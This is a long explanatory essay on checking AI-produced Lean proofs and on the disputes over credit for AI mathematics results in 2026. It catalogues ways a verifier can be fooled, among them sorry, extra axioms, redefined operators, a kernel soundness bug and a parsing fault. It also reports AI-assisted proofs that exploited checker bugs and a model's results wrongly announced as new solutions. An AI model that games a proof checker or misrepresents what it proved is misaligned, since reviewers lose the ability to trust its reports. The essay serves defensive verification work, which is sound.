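People and AI models rarely write these objects directly. They write tactics, which are commands such as "simplify" or "use induction", and Lean turns them into a full proof object. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks the object. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide by the developer of another checker, the kernel contains only what is needed to build and check expressions in Lean's logic. A faulty tactic can at worst produce a faulty proof, which the kernel rejects.

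The length of a proof doesn't affect how far you can trust it once Lean's kernel has checked it. Suppose that each page of a paper has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake that the referee misses. A 10-page paper then has about a 1% chance of containing an undetected mistake, and a 1,000-page paper has about a 63% chance. The kernel applies the same rules to every step. It can accept an incorrect proof only if its code or Lean's logic has a flaw, and a long proof that never relies on the flaw is as safe as a short one.

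If the final proof object has the right type, the theorem is true no matter how the proof was found, even if a model guessed it after a million failures.

Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics that human experts review. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that it has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Formalizing proofs used to be slow. Formalizing Thomas Hales's own proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years.

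### What each check catches

In the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean's developers distinguish honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit the system to mislead the reader. They put unreviewed AI proofs in the malicious category and recommend the strictest checks for them.

Toy files show why one check isn't enough. *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, by the pseudonymous Sonny, presents six misleading variations on the theorem that 2 + 2 = 4, all of which compile.

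| Statement | Trick | Axioms that Lean lists | Running the stored proof through the kernel again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = 4 | None | None | Accepted |
| 2 + 2 = 5 | The word `sorry` instead of a proof | `sorryAx` | Accepted |
| 2 + 2 = 5 | An extra axiom that 2 + 2 = 5 | The extra axiom | Accepted |
| 2 + 2 = 5 | A number system with only one number | One standard axiom | Accepted |
| 2 + 2 = 5 | A new meaning for the plus sign | None | Accepted |
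| 1 is prime | A faulty definition of "prime" | One standard axiom | Accepted |
| 2 + 2 = 5 | A setting that turns the kernel check off | None | Rejected |

Checking should start with the statement and every definition it depends on. Three of the tricks are there, and no automatic check of the proof will find them. In one system, the only number is 0, so 2, 4 and 5 all mean 0 and 2 + 2 = 5 is true. In the next file, plus means "add, and then add one more". In the prime number file, the definition doesn't require a prime to be at least 2. In all three, Lean accepts a valid proof, but the statement doesn't mean what it appears to mean.

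The next step is to compile the code, which makes Lean build every proof and send it to the kernel. This catches honest mistakes, such as a lemma that doesn't apply or a case the author forgot. Compiling also runs any commands in the files, so an untrusted proof belongs in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can't do damage.

Compiling a large proof can require a powerful computer. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of Kevin Buzzard's Lean project, describes an attempt to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The author's own machine ran out of memory, and the proof compiled only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

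A Lean file can compile with parts of a proof missing. The keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, which lets people write an outline and fill in the parts later. Lean gives a warning where the word appears, but someone who looks only at the main theorem may miss a `sorry` in another file. The Lean Language Reference notes that the editor still shows two blue ticks next to the main theorem in this case.

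A command that lists axioms finds the gap, because Lean converts each `sorry` into an axiom with the name `sorryAx`. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three:

- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Classical.choice` lets a proof pick an object from any collection that isn't empty, even without a rule for picking it.
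- `Quot.sound` lets a proof treat related objects as equal, in the way that a clock treats 1 and 13 as the same hour.

Any other axiom on the list needs an explanation. An author may have a good reason to add one, such as to use a published theorem that nobody has formalized yet. The result is then only as reliable as that theorem.

The list doesn't expose the last trick in the table, where Lean never checked the proof at all, but running the stored proof through the kernel again exposes it. A tool called comparator includes this check and also tests whether the proof is of the intended theorem, which the user states without a proof in a separate, trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, exports it as plain data, checks the data with the kernel, and confirms that the theorem it proves is identical to the one in the trusted file.

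Comparator would reject the file with the altered plus sign if the trusted file used the ordinary one. But it can't detect errors in the trusted file itself. If a user copied Sonny's definition of "prime" into that file, Comparator would accept a proof that 1 is prime.

### When the statement is wrong

Trying to prove a wrong statement sometimes exposes the mistake. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. But in Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Anyone who tried to prove it would get stuck and eventually find out why.

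Statements that are too weak are more dangerous, because a proof of them passes the check without trouble. For example, the formal theorem that OpenAI first offered for Yang–Mills theory was slightly too weak for the claim. In OpenAI's October release, 290 results have Lean code, and Xena reports that for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem.

OpenAI's paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, without restrictions, but the main theorem in the Lean file is a more limited result, Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never said that the Lean files covered everything, but a reader who saw "proof" and "Lean code" side by side could easily assume they did.

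A smaller project had the same problem. After reading Buzzard's blog, the people behind a website checked the 26 Lean files that its pages relied on. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports that six kernels accepted all 26 files, but that 13 statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved.

A statement is easier to read when more of its vocabulary is already in Mathlib. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, but the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium problem about the geometry of shapes defined by polynomial equations, takes over 10,000 because Mathlib lacks some of the concepts. A company called Axiom has used Lean to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions in its statement take up about 5,600 lines, scattered through a library of AI-written code. According to the Xena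 post, its author had not, as of November, met anyone who claimed to have checked all of these definitions.

The post argues that the existence of Axiom's proof is the best evidence that those definitions are correct. This reasoning makes sense for some mistakes. If the file had defined one of the groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem that the list is complete would be false. But a definition that was too broad would make the theorem easier to prove, and an entry that accidentally covered every finite group would make it trivial.

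Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that computers can't take over this job in general. They show that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is harder than the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. No algorithm can do that for every program. Their result rules out a method that works for every text, but people and AI models can still get a particular statement right, and a mathematician with twenty lines to read usually can. AI can also help by translating Lean back into ordinary language, as it does on Prove2Me, but someone has to decide whether the translation is what mathematicians meant.

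### Bugs in the kernel

The kernel is a program too, and in July 2026 it accepted a false theorem. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean that he had produced with AI assistance. It had no gaps, but it relied on a bug that made the kernel drop part of a certain complicated kind of definition without checking it.

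Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the report, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026).

Independent checkers are supposed to protect against this. These separate programs read the exported proof and apply Lean's rules themselves, so a bug in the official kernel should not be in all of them. The main one is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. But a week-old copy of nanoda had also accepted the Collatz proof because of an unrelated bug, which nanoda's developers had fixed a week before the kernel bug came to light. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. If it had, the two checkers gave less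 protection than two independent programs should, because a single proof can be designed to exploit both bugs once they are known.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, took this as evidence against the whole approach. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote on 30 July that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Such cases emerged two days later, after Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system for cybersecurity to search for more mistakes in the Lean kernel. De Moura reports that nanoda caught every mistake the system found. These mistakes came from a deliberate search, not from someone's attempt to prove a theorem, but they show that a second kernel helps if it is up to date.

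Bugs outside the kernel can also be misleading. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security researcher Ilunga (2026), shows a few lines of nonsense with Lean's blue ticks beside them. The cause was a fault in how Lean splits strings of text. It affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, which was the version used for Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. That was a good reason to check the exported proof with other programs instead of relying on the ticks.

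Lean's developers have since added checkers that have themselves been proved correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, which Claude wrote under close supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), the group that develops Lean. Its proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a counterpart in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Con-leche could therefore accept a false theorem only if set theory were inconsistent, or if something went wrong in the compiler or the other software it needs to run. To guard against such software errors, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. The translation, con-ron, comes with a proof that it follows the same procedure, and the Rust compiler is unlikely to have the same bug as Lean's.

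This is slightly circular, because the official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct. But for the circularity to cause an error, a bug would have to make the kernel accept a bad proof about con-leche, and con-leche would then have to accept the same false theorem as the other checkers. This is far less likely than a bug in one program.

Nobody seems to have seen an AI agent cheat by exploiting a bug in Lean without being asked to. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that every agent he has seen try this had been asked to. But models are good at finding such bugs, so developers can't assume this will last.

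### The Riemann hypothesis

The largest test of this procedure began on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that there was a four-page note but no paper. Mathematicians therefore could not begin by reading the argument, as they usually do, but they could still find out whether the theorem was true.

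Andrew Sutherland of MIT had most of the answer that evening. The table gives the main results from Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

| Check | Result | Finished on 20 November (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | No errors | 16:43 |
| List the axioms | Only the three standard ones | Time not given |
| Official kernel, one file at a time | Accepted all | About 18:17 |
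| nanoda, on the whole exported proof | Accepted, in 28 minutes | 19:05 |
| con-leche, on the whole exported proof | Accepted, in just over 3 minutes | 21:19 |
| con-leche, comparing the theorems with a trusted file | All five match | 21:19 |
| lean4lean, another independent checker, one file at a time | Accepted all | About 21:55 |

Sutherland also compared the release's copy of Mathlib with the official one and found the files identical, byte for byte. This rules out cheating by changing Mathlib's definition of the zeta function while leaving the statement alone.

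A few runs had problems. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with the latest Lean release could neither accept nor reject the proof, because they didn't support one kind of definition in it. A newer con-leche could handle the definition. lean4lean reached its step limit on five files but accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. At 22:05, the official kernel was still checking the exported proof, and comparator was still running.

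Those runs had finished by the next afternoon. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that comparator and con-leche had both confirmed the theorem's statement, and that the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers had accepted the exported proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same export. The communities wrote that they had "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, an organization that supports the library, endorsed the joint statement.

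The checkers read an export that contained only data, so any harmful commands hidden in the 17 million lines could not have affected them. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo reports the same result from a separate check in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Everything compiled, and both the official kernel and nanoda found no errors. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their tests with the help of Claude Code, but a reader who is uneasy about using Claude to check Claude's proof can run the same programs without it. The fastest check takes under four minutes on a large enough machine, with about 50 gigabytes of memory.

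The part that people had to read was tiny. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that two short files contain all the claims and that the other 175,185 exist to support them. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis isn't even Alpöge's. It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. In words, it is:

*If the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.*

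The negative even numbers are the trivial zeros, which were already known and which the hypothesis leaves out. The condition about 1 is there because Mathlib assigns the zeta function an arbitrary value at 1. The function is undefined at that point, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

Each condition needs this kind of attention, because a small change could have made the theorem much weaker. Suppose the statement had covered only zeros with real part greater than 7/8. None of these can have real part 1/2, so the statement would be true only if there were no such zeros, which OpenAI's model had proved in October. Every kernel would have accepted a proof of that statement under the name "Riemann hypothesis", so only someone reading the statement would have noticed the difference.

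### The generalized hypothesis

Alpöge's release also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. The zeta function adds up 1/nˢ for every positive whole number n. A Dirichlet L-function does the same, but multiplies each term by a weight that depends on the remainder when n is divided by some fixed number. If that number is 4, for example, the weights can be +1 for remainder 1, −1 for remainder 3 and 0 for even numbers. The hypothesis is that the relevant zeros of all these functions also have real part 1/2. Mathematicians sometimes use the same name for a claim about a wider family of functions, which the release doesn't cover.

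The joint statement certifies only the original hypothesis and doesn't mention the generalized one. That was still the case on 26 November, according to Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The omission reflects who has read the theorem statements, not doubt about the proof. The kernels accepted all five of the release's main theorems, including the general ones, and Sutherland confirmed that all five match the trusted file. But the three statements about Dirichlet L-functions are Alpöge's own and had not been through years of use in Mathlib.

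They contain at least one detail that is easy to get wrong. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the statements clause by clause and finds that two of them depend on the difference between "greater than 0" and "at least 0". A simple case shows why. Give every odd number the weight 1 and every even number the weight 0. The resulting L-function is

L(s) = (1 − 2⁻ˢ) ζ(s).

The factor in brackets is zero at s = 0 and at evenly spaced points directly above and below it, about 9.06 apart. All these zeros have real part 0, not 1/2, so mathematicians leave them out of the hypothesis. Alpöge's statement excludes them by requiring the real part to be strictly greater than 0, and it would have been false if it had required only "at least 0".

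So the release has the right condition here. Rubinstein also gives the five theorems in Lean and explains why they express the two hypotheses. Together with the machine checks, this is strong evidence for the generalized result, although fewer experts have vetted its wording than Mathlib's. The vetting that remains is modest, since the statements total only twenty-odd lines.

### Proofs without a formal version

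More than half of the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release have no Lean code, including the three that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error. Lean's kernel would have rejected the faulty step. Any line of a proof in ordinary language could contain an error, and the risk increases with the proof's length and the number of other unchecked results it uses. Once a Lean proof has passed the checks above, almost all the remaining risk is that its formal statement doesn't match the intended theorem.

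When a result has both a paper and a Lean proof, the Lean proof supports the theorem but not necessarily the paper's argument. Bastounis and colleagues show this with a school-level example. They gave GPT-6 Astra the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, along with a wrong proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that gives −1, but the expression equals 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might conclude that the original argument was right.

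Bastounis and colleagues found milder mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. At one point the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the closest theorem in the Lean code needs five. Elsewhere the paper and the code prove different bounds by different methods. They don't say that the paper is wrong, and the Lean theorem about the fluid is unaffected. But a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative bound in new work can't cite the Lean code for it and has to check the paper's argument by hand.

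AI can also help check a paper's proofs, if it follows the paper's own steps instead of finding a better route. *KAPPA* (Wang, 2026) describes a team of agents that translates a paper's proofs into Lean result by result and reports where a step fails or relies on something unproved. Wang tried it on early versions of three published statistics papers that later needed corrections. Without seeing the corrections, the agents found the known error in each paper, along with other problems that Wang confirmed by hand. The test covered only three papers, all known to contain mistakes, so it can't show how often the agents would miss an error or raise a false alarm about a sound proof.

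## Review by mathematicians: novelty, credit and understanding

Lean can check that a proof is correct, but not whether somebody has already published the theorem, whose ideas the proof uses, or whether anyone can follow it. People have to judge these questions, which led to some of the most bitter arguments about the results of 2026.

### Whether a result is new

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. The model had actually found papers in which people had already solved them. Thomas Bloom's website listed the problems as open, but Bloom explained that this only meant he personally didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the announcement.

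The model was still useful because it found papers that Bloom had missed. But finding a published proof is a different ability from inventing one. A list that describes a problem as open is weak evidence that nobody has solved it, especially if few people have looked.

A literature search should begin with the theorem itself, in every form that a specialist might have used. A question about graphs, for example, may have been answered in terms of matrices by someone who never used the word "graph". The search should then cover papers that cite the original source of the problem, since anyone who knowingly solved it would probably cite that source. The main steps of the proof need a separate search, because an old paper can contain the decisive idea without the theorem. Finally, someone should send the proof to people who have worked on the problem and give them time to read it.

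OpenAI's theorem on quantum parallel repetition shows why the time matters. Two cooperating players share entangled particles and play many copies of a game at once, and the theorem describes how fast their chance of winning every copy falls as the number of copies grows. Henry Yuen had proved a weaker version in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen recalls receiving a draft of the new proof a couple of days before writing his post, but the news came out before he had looked at it.

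If a careful literature search finds no earlier proof, a result is more likely to be new, but the search may have missed something. An author may have proved a more general theorem without mentioning the problem, or published the proof in a language or journal that the search doesn't cover. Some arguments circulate only in talks and emails. Anthropic had to revise its credits for the zeta theorem even though its agents had searched the literature.

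### Recent ideas in the August results

Nobody seems to have published OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 before OpenAI did, but at least two relied on other people's recent ideas, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

One is about how tightly balls of equal size can be packed in 1,000 or more dimensions. OpenAI's proof depends on an argument that Steven Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator published in 2016, but OpenAI's paper presented the argument as new. Miller says that OpenAI in effect plagiarized his research and that the case "points to research misconduct".

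The other result is the construction of a group that is not sofic. A group is a collection of operations, such as the symmetries of a shape, that can be combined and undone. It is sofic if shuffles of a finite set of objects can imitate it as closely as you like. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic. The key step in OpenAI's proof combines ideas from a 2016 paper and a 2019 paper.

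Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge believes that OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to credit those ideas in the paper. He objected mainly to the announcement, in which the company said that, for the ten problems, there had been "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, nevertheless called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

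OpenAI corrected the sentence about a decade without progress. A spokesperson said the company took responsibility for the results and would make small updates to the paper that week.

Miller's complaint is the more serious one, because a missing citation for a central argument takes credit from particular people. "Misconduct" usually implies intent or recklessness, however. A more innocent explanation is possible, because a model can reproduce an argument from its training data without being able to name the source. But OpenAI published the paper under its own name, so its staff were responsible for checking whether the argument had appeared before.

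The missing credit also affects what the results show about AI. If the main step came from a 2016 paper, the model found that a known argument would help with a famous problem, which is valuable, but it did not invent the argument.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

A literature search can't find work that exists only in private drafts. In early September Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had an unpublished proof about fluids when OpenAI started working on a closely related problem. The table combines the two sides' accounts.

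| Date | Event | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Alpöge and Buckmaster prove that an Euler fluid under a smooth force can blow up | Buckmaster |
| 28 August | OpenAI begins training its new model | OpenAI |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears that someone has solved two Millennium problems, and starts its agents | OpenAI |
| 3 September | Buckmaster tells a mathematician at OpenAI that the pair will soon publish work in this area | Buckmaster |
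| 5 September | OpenAI's agents find their Navier–Stokes proof | OpenAI |
| 6 September | OpenAI finishes checking the proof in Lean and tells Buckmaster about it | Both |
| 7 September | Alpöge and Buckmaster publish their Euler result | Public record |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its Navier–Stokes proof | Public record |

Alpöge and Buckmaster had extended Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's layered construction. Tao (2026) explains that each new layer is a small, rapidly varying correction. The slower motion already in the fluid amplifies this correction exponentially, and the correction becomes dominant just in time for the next layer to grow in the same way. Alpöge and Buckmaster found a way to keep the combined force smooth.

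Most of the public allegations come from Buckmaster, who also wrote that he was not accusing anyone of anything. Axios reports that he questioned whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue a line of research after learning about it from the pair's work. Few other people were trying to solve the Millennium problem with a smooth force, so he was suspicious when he heard that OpenAI had done it that way. He also asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the pair's Codex sessions, where they had put their drafts.

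Buckmaster also alleges that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck wanted Alpöge left out as an author because Alpöge works for Anthropic. Buckmaster says that when he threatened to make the conversations public, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?"

OpenAI says it contacted the pair because the rumour led it to believe they had also solved Navier–Stokes. It says it offered to publish at the same time and to recognize their priority in a joint announcement. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public, and says nobody looked up their user data to solve the problem. Scientific American quotes Bubeck telling reporters, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models". OpenAI does not discuss the allegations about authorship or Buckmaster's career in its announcement.

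Both sides agree that a rumour about other people's success led OpenAI to start. Even a vague rumour is useful, because it suggests that a problem can now be solved. They disagree about whether OpenAI also learned which method to use.

The similarity in method is weak evidence of copying because it has a plausible innocent explanation. OpenAI says it gave its agents all four versions of the Millennium problem, so nobody had to tell them to try the two that allow a force. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers were public, and an agent looking for a way to make a forced fluid blow up could easily have started there. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the approaches now appear different. This is hard to reconcile with Bubeck's comment that the two sides used a similar method for Navier–Stokes, although Altman may have been thinking of the Euler proofs.

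OpenAI considers it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's sessions helped its models, but can't rule it out. The timing allows for this, because the pair had their Euler proof almost two weeks before training began. According to Axios, OpenAI does not train on enterprise customers' data by default, but people with personal accounts have to opt out. Whether the pair's data could be used therefore depended on their type of account and its settings. Only OpenAI's training records could show whether the pair's drafts were in the training data, and even then it would be hard to measure how much they helped.

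A week after the dispute became public, Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026) proposed in *AI and Mathematical Research* that unpublished research should be protected by default and that nobody should exploit privileged access to other people's research. If companies followed the first proposal, mathematicians would not have to find a setting to protect a draft before typing it in.

The two sides also proved different theorems. The strongest result would be for a fluid with viscosity and no outside force, and neither side had one in September.

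| Published | Who | Viscosity | Outside force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September | Alpöge and Buckmaster | No (Euler) | Smooth |
| 8 September | OpenAI | No (Euler) | None |
| 8 September | OpenAI | Yes (Navier–Stokes) | Smooth |
| 20 November | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu | No (Euler) | None |
| 20 November | Alpöge and Buckmaster | Yes (Navier–Stokes) | None |

OpenAI acknowledges that the pair solved the forced Euler problem first. OpenAI was first to announce the unforced Euler and forced Navier–Stokes results. The pair's November theorem then settled the unforced Navier–Stokes question, which OpenAI's proof had left open. This theorem is stronger than OpenAI's because zero counts as a smooth force. A breakdown without a force is therefore also a breakdown with a smooth force, but a breakdown with a smooth force doesn't show that one can happen without a force.

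The unforced Navier–Stokes proof also uses a different method. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes it as one of the routes experts had expected to work. A computer first finds an approximate flow that repeats its pattern at smaller and smaller scales. A rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution exists close to it. The pair again relied heavily on AI. Both November fluid results have Lean proofs.

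### The Yang–Mills committee

OpenAI tried a more cautious procedure for the three results it announced on 26 October. According to 杨, it gave each one to a team of outside experts, called "shepherds". They were supposed to understand and verify the proof, explain it to others, check which earlier work it used and decide how to publish the material. The team for Yang–Mills theory consists of five physicists and mathematicians under the Nobel laureate David Gross.

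Physicists have used quantum Yang–Mills theory for decades to make accurate predictions, but their calculations produce infinities that they have to remove by a recipe. Nobody had shown that the theory is a consistent mathematical object in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). OpenAI's model proved that it is for the "pure" version, which includes force-carrying particles but no matter such as quarks.

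The Millennium problem also asks for proof of a mass gap, a minimum energy above zero that is needed to create anything out of empty space. In the theory's classical version, by contrast, waves can have as little energy as you like. Simulations strongly suggest that the quantum theory has a gap, but nobody had proved it by late November. The prize requires both parts, so the existence proof alone isn't enough.

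In a statement on 3 November, Douglas and colleagues said their main task was to make sure that the definitions and theorem in the Lean file match the standard ones in physics and mathematics. This was a sensible priority because mathematicians have long known how to construct a quantum theory of particles that never interact, so a theorem showing only that some consistent theory exists would not be new.

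The committee kept the proof private while it worked, and mathematicians grew frustrated. *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) reports that the written version was 1,147 pages long and would come out later than the Lean code. The committee put the first part online on 10 November, according to *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (Lausson, 2026).

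On 25 November Douglas and colleagues reported that the proof had passed their tests. The first version of the formal theorem was weak, and the proof didn't credit earlier work. They saw these two faults as good reasons to hold back such material for a short, fixed period, so that readers get the proof together with an account of what it establishes. But they decided that a group shouldn't set the policy it applies, so the committee will release everything immediately until physicists have discussed the question openly.

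OpenAI's claims go well beyond pure Yang–Mills theory. *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, from the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP), describes a larger result about quantum chromodynamics, the full theory of quarks and the strong force, and about completions of the Standard Model of particle physics. The committee's approval on 25 November covers only the first submission, on the pure theory, so the rest of OpenAI's material was published the same day and marked as unassessed.

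### What the Clay Institute requires

The Clay Mathematics Institute requires more than a correct proof before it will consider a prize. The author must publish the solution in a refereed journal of worldwide repute or an equivalent outlet, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians in general must accept the solution. Even if a journal had published one of the Navier–Stokes proofs in December 2026, the institute could not consider it before December 2028.

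The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, defends this slow process. The institute admits that it wrote the rules when formal verification was much less developed, but says their underlying principles, which concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", remain valid. Lean can settle correctness in a day, but the institute expects the journey from Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis to rigorous human understanding to be "arduous". Years may therefore pass after the proof before anyone is eligible for the prize.

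The only Millennium Prize awarded so far also took years. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003, in three dense papers that he never sent to a journal. Other mathematicians wrote out the details at book length, and the institute awarded him the prize in 2010, but he declined it. The wait was partly because nobody could be sure the proof was correct until experts had filled in the details. With a Lean proof, experts would do the same work only to understand it.

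### When nobody can read the proof

Tao ranks the three results that Alpöge announced on 20 November by how well people have "digested" them. The unforced Euler proof is readable. The Navier–Stokes paper is readable in principle, with a clear strategy, but it still needs a professional write-up. The Riemann proof existed only as an enormous amount of Lean code. After a very early look, Tao thought it drew heavily on modern arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a web of conjectures that links number theory to other fields.

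Mathematicians normally expect a paper's authors to understand its argument, to have verified it themselves and to take responsibility for it. Authors also travel to give talks and answer questions about important results. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), by an advisory group of nine researchers, points out that a person can now prompt a model to produce a proof without being able to do any of this.

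Someone who has only the Lean code can use the theorem, but has to work out the idea behind the proof. Understanding that idea would let them ask which assumptions the proof needs and whether the same method would solve another problem. This understanding matters more for the Riemann hypothesis than for most problems, because mathematicians had already worked out many of its consequences, and much of what they still hoped to gain from a proof was an explanation.

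An explanation can still come later, as it did with Perelman. A Lean file contains every step needed to work one out, and the same models can help to write it. Alpöge and Buckmaster's forced Euler result provides some evidence for this. It began as a proof written by a model, which Buckmaster found extremely hard to read. Tao reports that they had spent weeks reworking it and released it much earlier than planned, but that Buckmaster could explain some of its key ideas to him over the phone. Tao also notes that the Riemann proof has a human author who can help people understand it.

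In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, Brune and van Erven (2026) expect explanation to become a central part of a mathematician's job. They borrow Tao's distinction between "proof scarcity", when finding proofs earned people publications and career advancement, and "proof abundance", when understanding is scarce instead.

This reply is convincing for a handful of famous theorems, which will attract plenty of readers, but less so for OpenAI's October release. If a specialist needed just one month to digest the work on each of its 372 problems, the release would take 31 years of specialists' time. Universities also give little credit for explaining somebody else's theorem. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which summarizes an October meeting of 32 mathematicians, recommends changing those incentives and creating more ways to publish exposition.

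A good explanation also cannot replace the experience of working on a problem. Yuen fell in love with quantum parallel repetition as a graduate student. He writes that working on it taught him a lot of mathematics and showed him that he could solve hard problems, and that he would not trade the experience for anything. Future students can read the finished proof, but they will have to learn on another problem. Many problems are still open, but there may be fewer that a student could solve and a model could not.

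### The advisory group's recommendations

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton raised the question of responsibility. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company's new model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems by 21 September, and OpenAI wanted advice on how to release the solutions. It had approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board, but they decided, with OpenAI's agreement, to form an independent group instead.

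AGMAI's members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) says that members are unpaid and have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public, apart from confidentiality requirements. But AGMAI has no power over any company's decisions.

AGMAI published its advice on 29 September, after more than 600 people answered its request for comments. AGMAI first asked companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other scientists can't use. The remaining recommendations are for companies that continue such testing. Alonso (2026) summarizes the main ones in *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*. A week after AGMAI published its advice, OpenAI released its 722 papers and said it had drawn on that advice.

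| Recommendation | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Not met. OpenAI says it is important to continue |
| Put results in an independent repository | Not met. OpenAI used its own page on GitHub and was still exploring alternatives |
| Be fully open about how the model produced the results | Partly met. OpenAI gave computing estimates, the number of problems attempted and ten summaries of the model's reasoning |
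| Pay for people to study the results, through outside non-profit organizations | Promised. OpenAI said it would fund workshops and conferences, but not who would run them |
| Give mathematicians fair access to the technology | Not met. OpenAI said it was working towards releasing the model |

OpenAI also published rules for citing and revising the papers, and promised better citations and explanations in future releases.

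The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) accuses OpenAI of ignoring AGMAI's "central premise" and showing total disregard for the norms of research. The first charge is fair, since OpenAI did what AGMAI had asked companies not to do. The second goes too far, because AGMAI expected companies to do so anyway and wrote most of its advice for that case, and OpenAI followed some of that advice. For example, it disclosed the number of problems attempted, which it had not done in August.

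The mathematician Matteo Capucci (2026) welcomed the advice and highlighted the point about access, which he read as saying that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians fair access to their best models than by solving the problems themselves. Access would also help with the other complaints, because specialists could run the models on problems they know well, and they are the people most likely to recognize an old idea in a new proof and to want to explain it.

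## How much people contributed

When a company credits a result to AI, people may still have done much of the work. A result comes from several kinds of decision, and either people or a model can make each of them:

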